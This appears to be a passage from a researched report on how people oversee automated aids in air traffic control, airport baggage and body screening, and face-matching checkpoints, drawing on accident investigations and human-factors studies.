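In this example, the radio call, the crew's response and the climb take 60 of the 101 seconds, and no improvement to the controller's screen can shorten them. That leaves the controller at most 41 seconds to notice the conflict, understand it and decide what to do. A clearer alert might save three or four seconds, whereas spotting the conflict a minute earlier would more than double the time available.

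### Washington: an alert that sounded often

The collision between an army helicopter and an airliner over the Potomac on the night of 29 January 2025 left much less time than this. The airliner was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, lists controller workload and the combining of control positions among the safety issues in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

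One controller was handling both the airliners and the helicopters before the midair collision. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board by the head of its controller-performance group, Wilson (2026) reports that the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident. His workload became manageable when one or two helicopters left, then increased again about 90 seconds before the collision.

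The conflict alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, according to the NTSB (2026). In the table above, the read-back would not have ended within 26 seconds, but this controller was faster. According to the NTSB's 2025 preliminary report, he asked the helicopter crew 20 seconds before impact whether they had the airliner in sight, and three seconds later he told them to pass behind it. The crew may not have received part of that instruction, because someone in the helicopter was pressing the transmit key at the time.

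His question makes sense given how the tower worked. Helicopter crews often agreed to keep clear of airliners by eye, which saved the controller work and had succeeded many times. Wilson argues that these successes led him to expect another and made a deviation harder to notice. This resembles complacency, except that the controller trusted a pilot rather than software.

The alert was a weak signal. Wilson reports that conflict alerts were common at the airport, which raised concern that controllers had become desensitised to them. Wilson also reports that an alert looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. The NTSB made two recommendations to the FAA about the alert system. Alerts that show severity should help controllers pick out the dangerous cases, but an alert that starts 26 seconds before impact leaves little time to act, even if the controller understands it at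 once. A second controller for the helicopters would probably have helped more.

The supervisor, who might have opened the second position, had been at work for over four hours and in the supervisor's position for over two. Wilson thinks this had probably reduced the supervisor's alertness. The union agreement that guarantees breaks for controllers did not cover supervisors.

No AI was involved. The conflict alert is conventional software, and here it correctly detected the danger.

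### LaGuardia: an alert that never came

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died and 39 other people were injured, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). Its findings may still change.

AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* reports that one controller was working both the ground and the runway frequencies during another emergency. He had cleared the jet to land, and about 12 seconds before touchdown he cleared the truck to cross the same runway, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jet hit the truck at 104 mph, roughly 2 seconds after touching down, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB Cites LaGuardia's Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (2026). The controller therefore had about 14 seconds to notice the mistake, transmit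 a correction and have the truck stop.

The controller noticed the problem without any alert and called for a stop. One of the firefighters heard "stop, stop, stop" but did not know who it was for, according to the Associated Press' *Firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia jet crash*. The firefighter understood when the controller named the truck, but it was already on the runway.

The tower had a surveillance system meant to warn of ground collisions. The truck carried no transponder, so the system could not reliably locate it and did not predict a conflict or raise an alarm. A controller who relies on such a system needs to know which vehicles it can track, because it may not warn about the others.

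Another automatic safeguard did work. Red lights at the runway entrance were on when the truck started to move, and they stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. The system is designed to switch them off two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the intersection. The lights correctly warned the truck's crew, but the controller had cleared them to proceed.

As far as the NTSB has reported, no AI was involved at LaGuardia either. In both accidents, the alert systems were the last safeguard against human errors. The accidents show how little a controller can do in the final half-minute, but not how well controllers catch bad advice from a machine. A tool that proposes clearances gives controllers an earlier chance to catch bad advice, when the advisory first appears on the screen.

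### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers have mostly studied whether controllers accept such advisories, which is easier to measure than whether they catch the wrong ones. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested 16 professional controllers to study "strategic conformance", meaning how closely a machine's way of solving a problem matches the person's own.

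The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Later they worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories replayed their own earlier solutions, in traffic the researchers had disguised so that nobody would recognise it. The other half were adequate but different solutions by their colleagues.

The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but still rejected them in almost a quarter of cases.

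*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a follow-up with 14 controllers, examined three possible explanations. People may solve the same problem differently at different times, they may rate a solution lower because they think a machine produced it, or the display may make a familiar solution look strange. Only the second is a bias against automation. If the first is right, a rejection may mean only that the controller would solve the problem differently today, and the acceptance rate is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked.

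An older experiment, reported in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005), gave experienced controllers a tool that detected conflicts. The tool improved their performance and reduced their workload while it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. This fits Bainbridge's argument, though one missed conflict in a simulator cannot show how often controllers would miss conflicts at work.

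### The MAHALO trials

The European project MAHALO tested both a machine's style and its explanations. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the trials, which involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analyse data from 32 of them in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised a program that did the routine work and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were converging. Some proposals followed the controller's own habits, some followed the group's, and some came from a learning program that searched for the best solution regardless of habit. The screen showed the proposed heading as a line, either alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with the diagram and a written explanation. Each controller worked through all nine combinations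 in two traffic scenarios, for a total of 18 runs.

Controllers could accept the heading, adjust it or choose another solution. In Sweden they could also reject the advisory outright and work with the other aircraft.

| Trial | Distance the optimised advisory aimed for | Advisories with the highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 miles | Optimised |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 miles | Depended on the display |
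| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group |

Personalisation therefore did not consistently give better results, partly because most controllers varied between attempts in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much space they left. The researchers also had too little data to train a stable model of each controller, so they built the personal advisories from whatever patterns they could find.

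Controllers whose usual spacing between aircraft was close to the machine's target generally responded better to the optimised advisories. In Italy's scenario B, when the advisories came with the fullest explanation, the median change to the proposed spacing was zero in this group and 2.57 miles in the other.

Explanations had no overall effect on acceptance, though the results leaned towards lower acceptance when the display gave more information. Westin and colleagues plausibly suggest that a controller who can see the machine's target distance can also see that it differs from their own. This is encouraging for oversight, because an explanation that helps people disagree for a good reason is useful even if it lowers the acceptance rate.

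In the project's design guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required". This is doubtful, because the controller needs information to judge whether the system is doing the right thing. The guidelines also recommend showing an advisory before the controller has decided what to do. That probably makes the advice more useful, but it leaves the controller without an independent solution to compare it with.

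Personalisation carries a similar risk, because controllers may be least likely to question a faulty advisory that matches their own style. Cocchioni and colleagues partly allow for this by arguing that the software should do more than imitate the controller, and should explain itself when it goes against the controller's preferences.

According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the European Commission's summary of the project, controllers were reluctant to base decisions on the machine's output without inspecting it first. But inspection was easy in the trials because each run contained only one conflict, controllers did not have to talk to pilots, and the simulation paused after every response while they filled in ratings. The trials also compared workable solutions and included no deliberately dangerous ones, so they do not show how many errors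 the same controllers would catch in busy traffic.

### An assistant that asks before it acts

Another way to protect the controller's attention is to let the software handle minor tasks but not conflicts. The European CODA project has designed such an assistant, and Veyrié and colleagues describe its rules. It can, for example, handle a transponder code change, prepare a standard arrival route or remind the controller to coordinate a flight with the next sector.

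The assistant may handle a task only if the task does not create or change a clearance that keeps aircraft apart and has no immediate effect on separation. The task's consequences must be limited, the controller must be able to see and reverse it, and the traffic must not make it unclear who should do it. The assistant may suggest slowing an aircraft to smooth the flow, but slowing it to avoid another aircraft remains the controller's job. The assistant may not handle any flight in a suspected conflict.

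The assistant works in three modes. In Manual, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it proposes to take over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it announces that it is taking over a task and goes ahead unless the controller objects.

It chooses the mode from three scores, for traffic, for pending tasks and for the controller's mental state, which it estimates from signals such as heart activity and eye movements. Each score combines the present level with a forecast:

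score = (weight of present × present level) + (weight of forecast × forecast level)

The levels run from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, medium traffic now and heavy traffic soon give a score of 2.5. If the highest of the three scores stays above a threshold for long enough, the assistant moves up a mode. It moves down at a lower threshold to avoid switching repeatedly between modes.

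The Proactive-Strong mode also requires a reliable reading of the controller's mental state. If the reading fails, the assistant switches to a lower mode, so a loose sensor could return work to the controller just as traffic peaks. That is probably still better than letting the assistant act on a wrong estimate of the controller's fatigue.

The display lists each task in either the controller's column or the assistant's, beside a timeline. When a task moves from one column to the other, a short message gives the reason, and the controller can take the task back. In an early version, controllers had 5 seconds to veto the assistant taking over a task. In the final workshop, they called this "much too short" and asked to be able to reclaim a task at any time before the assistant had begun it.

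They also wanted to see mode changes 5 to 6 minutes ahead and said that 3 minutes was becoming uncomfortable. The two airliners in the example above have less than 2 minutes, so a sudden handover of such a conflict would give controllers much less warning than they wanted for handing over routine paperwork.

Another weakness of a veto is that a controller who misses the message has in effect agreed. This rarely matters much with a transponder code. It could matter if the controller was deliberately delaying an instruction for a reason the assistant had no data about, and Veyrié and colleagues say the controller should take the task back in that case.

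The evidence is thin. It comes from three workshops with eight expert controllers, only two of whom attended the last one, where the comments on timing came up. The workshops collected opinions about a prototype and did not measure performance. One comment, "You don't want to lose time by checking," points to a problem for any such assistant. Controllers will not use an assistant they have to check constantly, but if they stop checking it, they may become complacent. The participants also recommended moderate use so that controllers would keep their skills.

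CODA is early research. SESAR 3 JU's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) set the project's target at level 2 of the nine-level technology readiness scale. It assumed that reliable assistants would one day make and carry out more complex decisions, so the strict limits in the 2026 design may not be permanent.

### What the controllers' federation wants

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), a partner in CODA, has written its own guidance, which its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) summarises. The federation wants the "human in control", meaning that controllers stay actively involved in the work while software offers information and recommendations.

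IFATCA objects to what it calls "left over" design, in which automation does the routine tasks and leaves the rare, complex ones to people. Bainbridge made the same objection more than 40 years earlier. By that standard, CODA is a partial improvement because software does routine tasks but controllers still resolve every conflict, so they keep practising the skill they most need in an emergency.

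The federation also wants designers to plan for failure. It wants tools to have clear modes and let controllers take tasks back quickly, and it wants controllers to have fallback procedures and training for working with degraded equipment. It would accept a tool that adds to controllers' workload only if safety and resilience improved, and would not consider fewer delays enough.

IFATCA represents controllers and has an interest in keeping them central to the work, so a regulator should ask for evidence that "human in control" is safer in each case. Keeping a person in every decision also carries risk, because that person can be tired, busy or wrong, as the controller at LaGuardia was. The working group does see potential for AI to improve forecasts of weather and traffic flow and to process speech and images, but it suspects that researchers' hopes of using AI to separate aircraft are too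 ambitious.

The federation argues that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully accountable for errors that originate in opaque or poorly integrated tools whose design they cannot influence. It wants designers, manufacturers, regulators and employers to share responsibility according to what each knew and controlled. After an accident, investigators could apply this by working out when the controller could first have seen the error and how long a correction would have taken. If the controller in the head-on example could not have seen the software's mistake until 50 seconds before the 5-mile limit, even an instant decision would have come too late, because the radio calls, the crew's response and the climb take 60 seconds.

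## Who decides when a machine flags a bag or a body scan

When software flags a cabin bag, a screener may decide from the image whether the bag needs a search, or the conveyor may send it to the search table automatically. In 2013, *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* described the screener who viewed the image as making the final decision on a bag. By 2021, airports in most countries that used explosives-detection software on cabin bags were sending flagged bags to search automatically, according to *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security. A person still decides whether the object is dangerous, but the software largely determines which bags that person opens. In some systems, a bag can reach the aircraft without anyone having looked at its contents.

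### From X-rays to a frame on the screen

A computed-tomography (CT) machine works like a hospital CT scanner. An X-ray source circles the bag, detectors record how much radiation gets through from each angle, and a computer combines the measurements into a three-dimensional picture. Different materials absorb different amounts of radiation, so the computer can estimate the density of each part of the bag. Software then divides the picture into objects, compares their properties with those of explosives, and draws a frame around any object that matches closely enough.

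CASRA distinguishes this material-based detection from the newer shape-based detection of guns and knives. Material-based detection is standard for checked bags and increasingly common for cabin bags. A screener needs to know which kind is running, because if the software checks only for explosives, the absence of a frame is no evidence that the bag is free of knives.

The oldest machines show a bag from one angle, and later ones show it from two. With CT, the screener can rotate the image and look behind an object that blocks the view.

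The National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection* lists three critical measures for explosives detection equipment: the probability of detection, the probability of a false alarm, and the number of bags it can process in a given time. A machine that flagged every bag would have a perfect detection rate, but the false alarms would stop the airport from operating.

Body scanners commonly use very short radio waves, which pass through clothing and reflect off skin and objects. Software marks any place where the reflection differs from what a body alone would normally produce. The mark does not identify the object, which may be something harmless, such as a handkerchief.

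Showing officers only a generic outline protects the passenger's privacy, but it also prevents them from checking the software's result against an image. A baggage screener can look again at the X-ray and see that the framed object is harmless. An officer at a body scanner can't do this, so clearing an alarm normally means a pat-down. If the scanner marks nothing, the officer has no image in which to notice what it missed. In this respect, the software has more influence over the outcome at a body scanner than at most X-ray lanes.

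### From the alarm to the police

Suppose the software draws a box around a fruitcake in a scanned bag. Where screeners are allowed to clear alarms on screen, the screener rotates the image, recognises the cake and releases the bag. If the screener is unsure, or the machine diverts flagged bags automatically, a second officer opens the bag at the search table, usually with the marked image on a nearby monitor, and may swab the cake for traces of explosives. The officer clears the bag if the cake explains the alarm and any swab is negative.

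If the swab also sets off an alarm, or nobody can explain the object, the supervisor decides. The police get involved when there may be a crime or an immediate danger. American screeners can stop a gun from going through the checkpoint but cannot arrest anyone, so the police decide what happens to the passenger who brought it.

A needless search is much easier to correct than a wrongly dismissed alarm. If the first screener sends a harmless cake to be searched, a colleague discovers the mistake within minutes. But when the first screener dismisses a correct alarm, the bag goes back to its owner and no colleague has a reason to check it.

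### Three ways to divide the work

Under full viewing, the screener examines every image, and the software draws frames on some of them. Under alarm-only viewing, the screener sees only the images the software has flagged. Under direct search, the machine sends every flagged bag to the search table, and a screener may or may not view the remaining images.

Alarm-only viewing saves the most screening time. If the software flags one bag in ten, screeners don't see images of the other nine. Large airports often screen checked bags this way.

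When screeners see only the bags that the software flags, nobody sees the threats it misses. If the software fails to flag a bomb, the bag continues to the aircraft, even if the screener is experienced, rested and fully authorised to stop any bag. Since the screener can only confirm or clear an alarm, the combined detection rate can never be higher than the software's own, and every true alarm the screener wrongly clears lowers it. Only people who test the software, for instance by sending bags with simulated threats through the system, can find its misses.

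When a screener views every image, they have at least a chance of seeing a bomb the machine missed. That chance depends on how well people search for something they almost never find.

### Ten threats in a million bags

The example of ten weapons among 100,000 bags, near the start, was generous. Suppose instead that 1,000,000 bags contain 10 threats, and that the software detects 90% of threats and wrongly flags 10% of harmless bags:

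true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.10 = 99,999

That makes 100,008 alarms, of which one in 11,112 is true, and the tenth threat sets off no alarm. A screener who handled 50 alarms a shift would see a true one about once every 222 shifts, or roughly once in a working year. If only bombs counted as threats, the interval would be far longer, and most screeners would never see a true alarm in their careers.

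Catching all ten threats would hardly change this, since only about one alarm in 10,000 would be true. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would help more, making about one alarm in 1,112 true. But for even half the alarms to be true, the software could flag only about one harmless bag in 111,000.

Because real threats are rare, a screener can miss one that is visible in the image or decide that an alarm is false, like the last several thousand.

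### Why people miss what they rarely see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with realistic X-ray images of baggage, and misses rose from 20% to 46% as the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 2%.

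Laboratory volunteers have little training and nothing at stake, so Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested whether new TSA officers also do worse when threats are rare. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Training had not removed the effect, though experienced officers might differ.

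Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a phone game called Airport Scanner. According to Medical Xpress (2013), players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of a group of 30 very rare ones. Half the bags contained something to find, so players had plenty of reason to keep looking, but they struggled with the specific items they had seldom seen. A screener who finds pocket knives every day may therefore still be poor at spotting a bomb, although trained officers, unlike the players, have studied images of bombs.

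Haste is one possible cause. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row start to answer faster, and in some experiments they caught many of their own misses when allowed to correct their last answer. But haste cannot be the full explanation. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes research in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. The participants raised more false alarms than usual, but they did not say "yes" any faster. They seem to have wanted more evidence before saying "no", the less common answer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* adds that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so they never look directly at some threats.

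The low-prevalence effect has been hard to remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, still called the effect stubborn. The failure of paired searching suggests that putting a second officer in front of the same screen may not make a checkpoint safer.

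### Screeners who dismiss correct alarms

Software that marks suspicious objects should help with rare threats because boredom doesn't affect it, but in practice the gain depends on how screeners respond to the marks.

In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested screeners from two international airports under three conditions. Screeners worked without software, with software that marked the image with frames they could dismiss, or with a machine that decided automatically. Those with less than a year on the job found substantially more explosives with the software. Experienced screeners recognised complete bombs well without it, and it helped them only with a type of explosive threat that was harder to detect. Overall detection was best when the machine decided automatically, but there were slightly more false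 alarms.

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) describes a simulation with 122 screeners that examined why people clear correct alarms. The researchers varied how often the software flagged threats and how often it flagged harmless bags. CASRA gives the figures.

| Simulated software | Explosive threats flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were true | Alarms screeners acted on |
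|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set for fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns show that screeners acted on about as many alarms as were true, though not always the right ones. They did better than chance, acting on true alarms more often than on false ones. But with the typical software they still dismissed about half the true alarms on the most difficult threats, a pattern psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

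A 30% rate of true alarms was low enough to make trained people ignore many correct warnings. In real screening, the rate is far lower. No experiment has shown that screeners would follow the pattern down to one alarm in 11,112, and airports use tests and artificial threats to prevent this.

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), a later study by the same three researchers, tested whether harder images change how screeners use the software. It analysed results from 98 of the 100 certified screeners recruited at one international airport. Each viewed 384 images, 16 with a bomb and 32 with a gun or knife, and had up to 15 seconds per image, a limit that many airports use. One group worked without software. The other two had frames on 12 of the 16 bombs and on 34 harmless images, with easier images for one group and harder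 ones for the other. The screeners knew the software's error rates beforehand.

The screeners dismissed 42% of the correct alarms on the easier images and 54% on the harder ones. They also missed most of the bombs that the software had not flagged, 60% on the easier images and 82% on the harder ones. So the same people distrusted the software when it raised an alarm and relied on it when it didn't, which is a form of automation bias. Each reaction makes sense by itself, since most alarms were false and most unflagged bags were harmless.

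These rates allow estimates of how the three arrangements would perform on the harder images. The estimates assume that a hand search always finds the bomb and that screeners would treat each kind of image as they did in the experiment.

| Arrangement | Bombs found | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|
| Full viewing, alarms cleared on screen | 39% | 3% |
| Alarm-only viewing, alarms cleared on screen | 35% | 1% |
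| Direct search, nobody views the other images | 75% | 9% |
| Direct search, a screener views the other images | 80% | 12% |

Roughly twice as many bombs are found when screeners cannot dismiss an alarm. If screeners do not view unflagged bags, only 4 or 5 more bombs in 100 are missed, because screeners found so few of the bombs in those bags. On the easier images, 10 more in 100 are missed. But the software in this experiment flagged only explosives, and screeners found guns and knives well without its help. If nobody had viewed the unflagged images, nearly all the guns and knives would have gone through.

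Huegli and colleagues conclude that flagged bags should always be searched further and that screeners should still inspect every image. In the earlier experiment's terms, airports should tell staff to search every flagged bag whenever fewer than half of alarms are true, which would nearly always be the case at a real checkpoint.

Searching every bag the software flags would burden passengers and staff. In the million-bag example, 99,999 harmless bags would be searched. If screeners decided which flagged bags to search, and behaved as they did on the harder images, they would send only about 8,000 harmless bags to search, but they would also release about 5 of the 9 threats that the software had caught. CASRA considers it practical to search 5% of all bags without extra staff, and impractical to search 20%. At 10%, an airport would probably need more staff or have to accept longer queues.

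A weakness of the recommendation is that direct search may move part of the attention problem from the screen to the search table. An officer who opens 11,111 harmless bags for each dangerous one is also looking for something very rare. These experiments measured decisions about images and did not measure how carefully people search bags after months of finding nothing. Still, a searcher can handle and swab the object, which gives much better evidence than an image.

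The evidence also comes largely from one Swiss research group, whose experiments contained far more bombs than screeners would encounter at any airport. In the 2022 study, screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire had no significant relationship with how often they followed the software, so asking staff whether they trust a machine is a poor way for managers to find out how they use it.

### Newer detectors and their training images

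Software has improved since these experiments. CASRA wrote in 2021 that some updated two-view machines detected more than 80% of explosives with false alarm rates below 10%. It also reported a forecast from airports and manufacturers that CT machines might get below 5%. In the million-bag example, a 5% rate would halve the number of searches, but only about one alarm in 5,556 would be true.

Developers have also extended detection to more kinds of object. Airports were already testing algorithms for guns and knives in 2019, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. *Semi-supervised contour-driven broad learning system for autonomous segmentation*, from December 2024, describes a program that also traces the outline of a prohibited item. The program is semi-supervised, meaning that it learns partly from unlabelled images, which reduces the work of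 labelling. An accurate outline could help a screener judge whether the software has found a knife or has merged two harmless objects into the shape of a knife.

Real threats are too rare to supply many training images, so developers make their own. In July 2026, the research arm of the US Department of Homeland Security released a set of synthetic baggage images to speed up this work and reduce false alarms, Newsroom America reported. Synthetic images are cheap to produce and come with exact labels. But a program may learn to recognise how the images were made and then do worse on real bags, so it still needs to be tested at an airport even if it does well on synthetic images.

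Screening for more categories of item also produces more alarms. If a lane has separate detectors for explosives, guns and knives, and each wrongly flags 3% of harmless bags independently, the lane will flag almost 9% of them. An airport that adds a detector needs to check the total number of alarms per bag as well as the new detector's accuracy.

### Threat image projection

Because screeners rarely see real threats, many airports add fictional ones. Threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener makes a decision as usual, and the system then reveals that the threat was fictional and records whether the screener found it.

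*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists three purposes for projecting artificial threats into X-ray images: to make threats more frequent, to give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and to measure their performance. Together with covert tests, projection raises the share of images with a threat to about 2–4%, according to Huegli and colleagues. At 2%, a million bags would contain 20,000 artificial threats alongside the 10 real ones, so a screener would see a threat in about one of every 50 images instead of one in 100,000.

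There is good reason to expect threat image projection to help. In Wolfe's study of TSA officers, screening a set of bags with many threats improved performance on the next set, and in the laboratory, such bursts with feedback were the only remedy that worked. But projection at a 2% rate should only reduce the problem, since Wolfe's volunteers missed 46% of targets at that rate in realistic baggage images. However, in breast screening, which is also a search for rare targets, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

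Measuring a screener's performance with projected threats takes more data than a supervisor might expect. If a screener finds 16 of 20 projected threats in a month, the score is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Ranking staff on one month's results would mostly reward luck. The stored images also have to look real and change often enough that screeners cannot memorize them.

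Threat image projection tests only the screener viewing the images. It cannot test a hand search, because the bag contains no threat. When screeners view only images that trigger an alarm, it also cannot measure how many threats the software failed to flag. Covert testers, who carry simulated threats through the checkpoint, can test the machine, the screener and the search together.

The two kinds of test can give very different impressions. *Semi-supervised contour-driven broad learning system for autonomous segmentation* cites studies in which human operators had success rates of 80–90%. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that TSA failed to stop 95% of dangerous items in a covert internal test by the Department of Homeland Security in 2015. That test is more than ten years old and is weak evidence about today's equipment, but it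 shows why an airport should not treat a good score at the screen as proof that the whole checkpoint works.

### Screening from another room

In remote screening, officers examine X-ray images in a room elsewhere in the building while colleagues at the lanes handle passengers and search bags. Live Science described trials in Brussels and Bristol and a new facility in Calgary.

People who have found one object in an image often fail to find a second or third, and researchers have recommended quieter surroundings as a partial remedy. A frame that software draws around an object could plausibly cause the same problem if a screener identifies the framed object and moves on without examining the rest of the bag. The 2022 Swiss experiment could not test this because no image contained more than one threat.

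The success rate at Brussels had risen by 16%, according to the same article. If that is a relative increase, it would take a detection rate of 70% to about 81%, a substantial gain for such a simple change. But a trial at a working airport often changes several things at once, including staffing and equipment, so the quiet room may not account for the whole increase.

Remote screening also lets an airport share work between lanes, so that screeners do not sit idle at one while images pile up at another. But the remote screener cannot look at the bag itself or question the passenger, and the officer at the search table has only the marked image and perhaps a short message. If the message is vague, the officer may find something harmless near the marked spot and stop there. An airport therefore needs to decide who can release the bag when the two disagree. Letting the remote screener confirm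 that the officer has found the marked object would be a sensible rule.

TSA has been testing what Fodor's *A Major Change Could Be Coming to Airport Security* calls a remote screening facility at Boston Logan. The facility is meant to shorten passengers' waits and, despite the name, does not necessarily involve officers reviewing images from another room.

### Who would have supervised a contractor's machines

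Private companies screen passengers at 20 American airports under TSA's Screening Partnership Program. The companies work for TSA and must use its procedures and equipment, according to the agency's *Screening Partnership Program*. A TSA Federal Security Director remains in charge of security and incidents. TSA therefore supervises the screeners and controls the baggage scanners, including when a scanner doesn't work as expected.

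In May 2026, TSA proposed to change this with a programme called Gold+. NPR's *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports* reported that contractors would have taken responsibility for the equipment, while TSA kept its oversight role and promised new technology, including AI tools. The contractors would still have had to meet TSA's standards and use approved equipment, according to Vasile's *TSA Scraps 'Gold+'* (2026).

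TSA abandoned Gold+ that summer, before any airport had switched to it. *What to know about TSA Gold+* (PBS, 2026) named Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines as the first three airports to opt in, though Des Moines told Vasile's outlet that it was only exploring the idea. On 24 August, Tampa withdrew and TSA (2026) announced that an "evolved" version of the existing partnership programme would replace Gold+. In September, *TSA's Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled* (Berg, 2026) reported that the agency had not given a specific reason.

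The American Federation of Government Employees, the union that represents TSA officers, had sued for records about the programme, according to Federal News Network's *TSA to replace 'Gold+' in privatization push* (2026). Its president, Everett Kelley, told Congress that the government would be giving up "direct operational control" of its most sensitive screening technology. The union was also protecting its members' jobs, and private screening is common in Europe, where more than 80% of commercial airports use it, according to PBS. But hiring private staff is a separate decision from letting a contractor run the detection software, and Kelley's objection to the latter is serious.

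A contractor whose pay depended on short queues would have a reason to raise the alarm threshold. The queue would move faster, fewer passengers would complain about searches, and the extra misses would go unnoticed. Having tired staff clear alarms more quickly would also shorten queues, but changing the threshold affects every bag in every lane at once. An inspector who watched the checkpoint for a day would see officers following the procedures.

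TSA could guard against this by locking the thresholds itself and requiring approval for every software update. It would need alarm records directly from the machines, plus projection results and covert tests that the contractor did not run. European rules already require explosives detectors for cabin bags to meet set performance standards, which shows that a regulator can set standards for machines it doesn't own.

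Vasile reports that TSA has not explained whether it will keep control of equipment under the evolved programme. Under the current programme, TSA monitors contractors' performance and lets them set staffing levels. That works if TSA can measure performance properly. A contractor that switched from full viewing to alarm-only viewing could cut staff and shorten queues in the same week, but only a test that included threats the software fails to flag would reveal the resulting loss of security.

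## Who decides when a face does not match

When face-matching software at an American checkpoint fails to match a traveller with a photograph, a TSA officer decides what happens next and can admit the traveller after comparing the two by eye. Officers have less discretion at body scanners, where clearing an alarm normally requires a pat-down. But people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. TSA's newest gates let matched travellers through without an officer checking their faces against the photographs.

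### From a photograph to a score

The software finds the face in the camera image, then turns and crops it so the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network converts the result into a template, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person until two pictures of the same person give similar lists, even if the lighting or haircut has changed. No single number corresponds to a feature an officer could check, such as the width of a nose.

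Comparing two templates, a and b, gives a similarity score. A common measure treats each list as a direction in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lists' overall size. Two identical templates score 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match.

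A false match occurs when the system accepts pictures of two different people as the same person. A false non-match occurs when it rejects two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, as in these invented figures for 100,000 travellers.

| Threshold | Random impostors accepted | Honest travellers rejected | Honest travellers sent to an officer |
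|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 200 |
| Middle | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| High | 1 in 10 million | 5% | 5,000 |

The high setting looks safest but gives officers 25 times as much work as the low one, and they would probably do it faster and less carefully. The figures for impostors are also optimistic, because someone who borrows a passport will choose one from a brother or a lookalike, not from a random stranger.

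Real software performs better than the figures in the table. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition for the US government, has found that leading programs wrongly reject well under 1% of pairs of border photographs that show the same person, at a threshold that accepts about one random impostor in a million.

The averages do not show how error rates differ between groups. In *Demographic Effects* (2019), NIST tested 189 programs on more than 18 million photographs. With good-quality images, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, and higher for women than for men. Some programs from Chinese developers did not have high false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data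 is a likely cause. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of 3.

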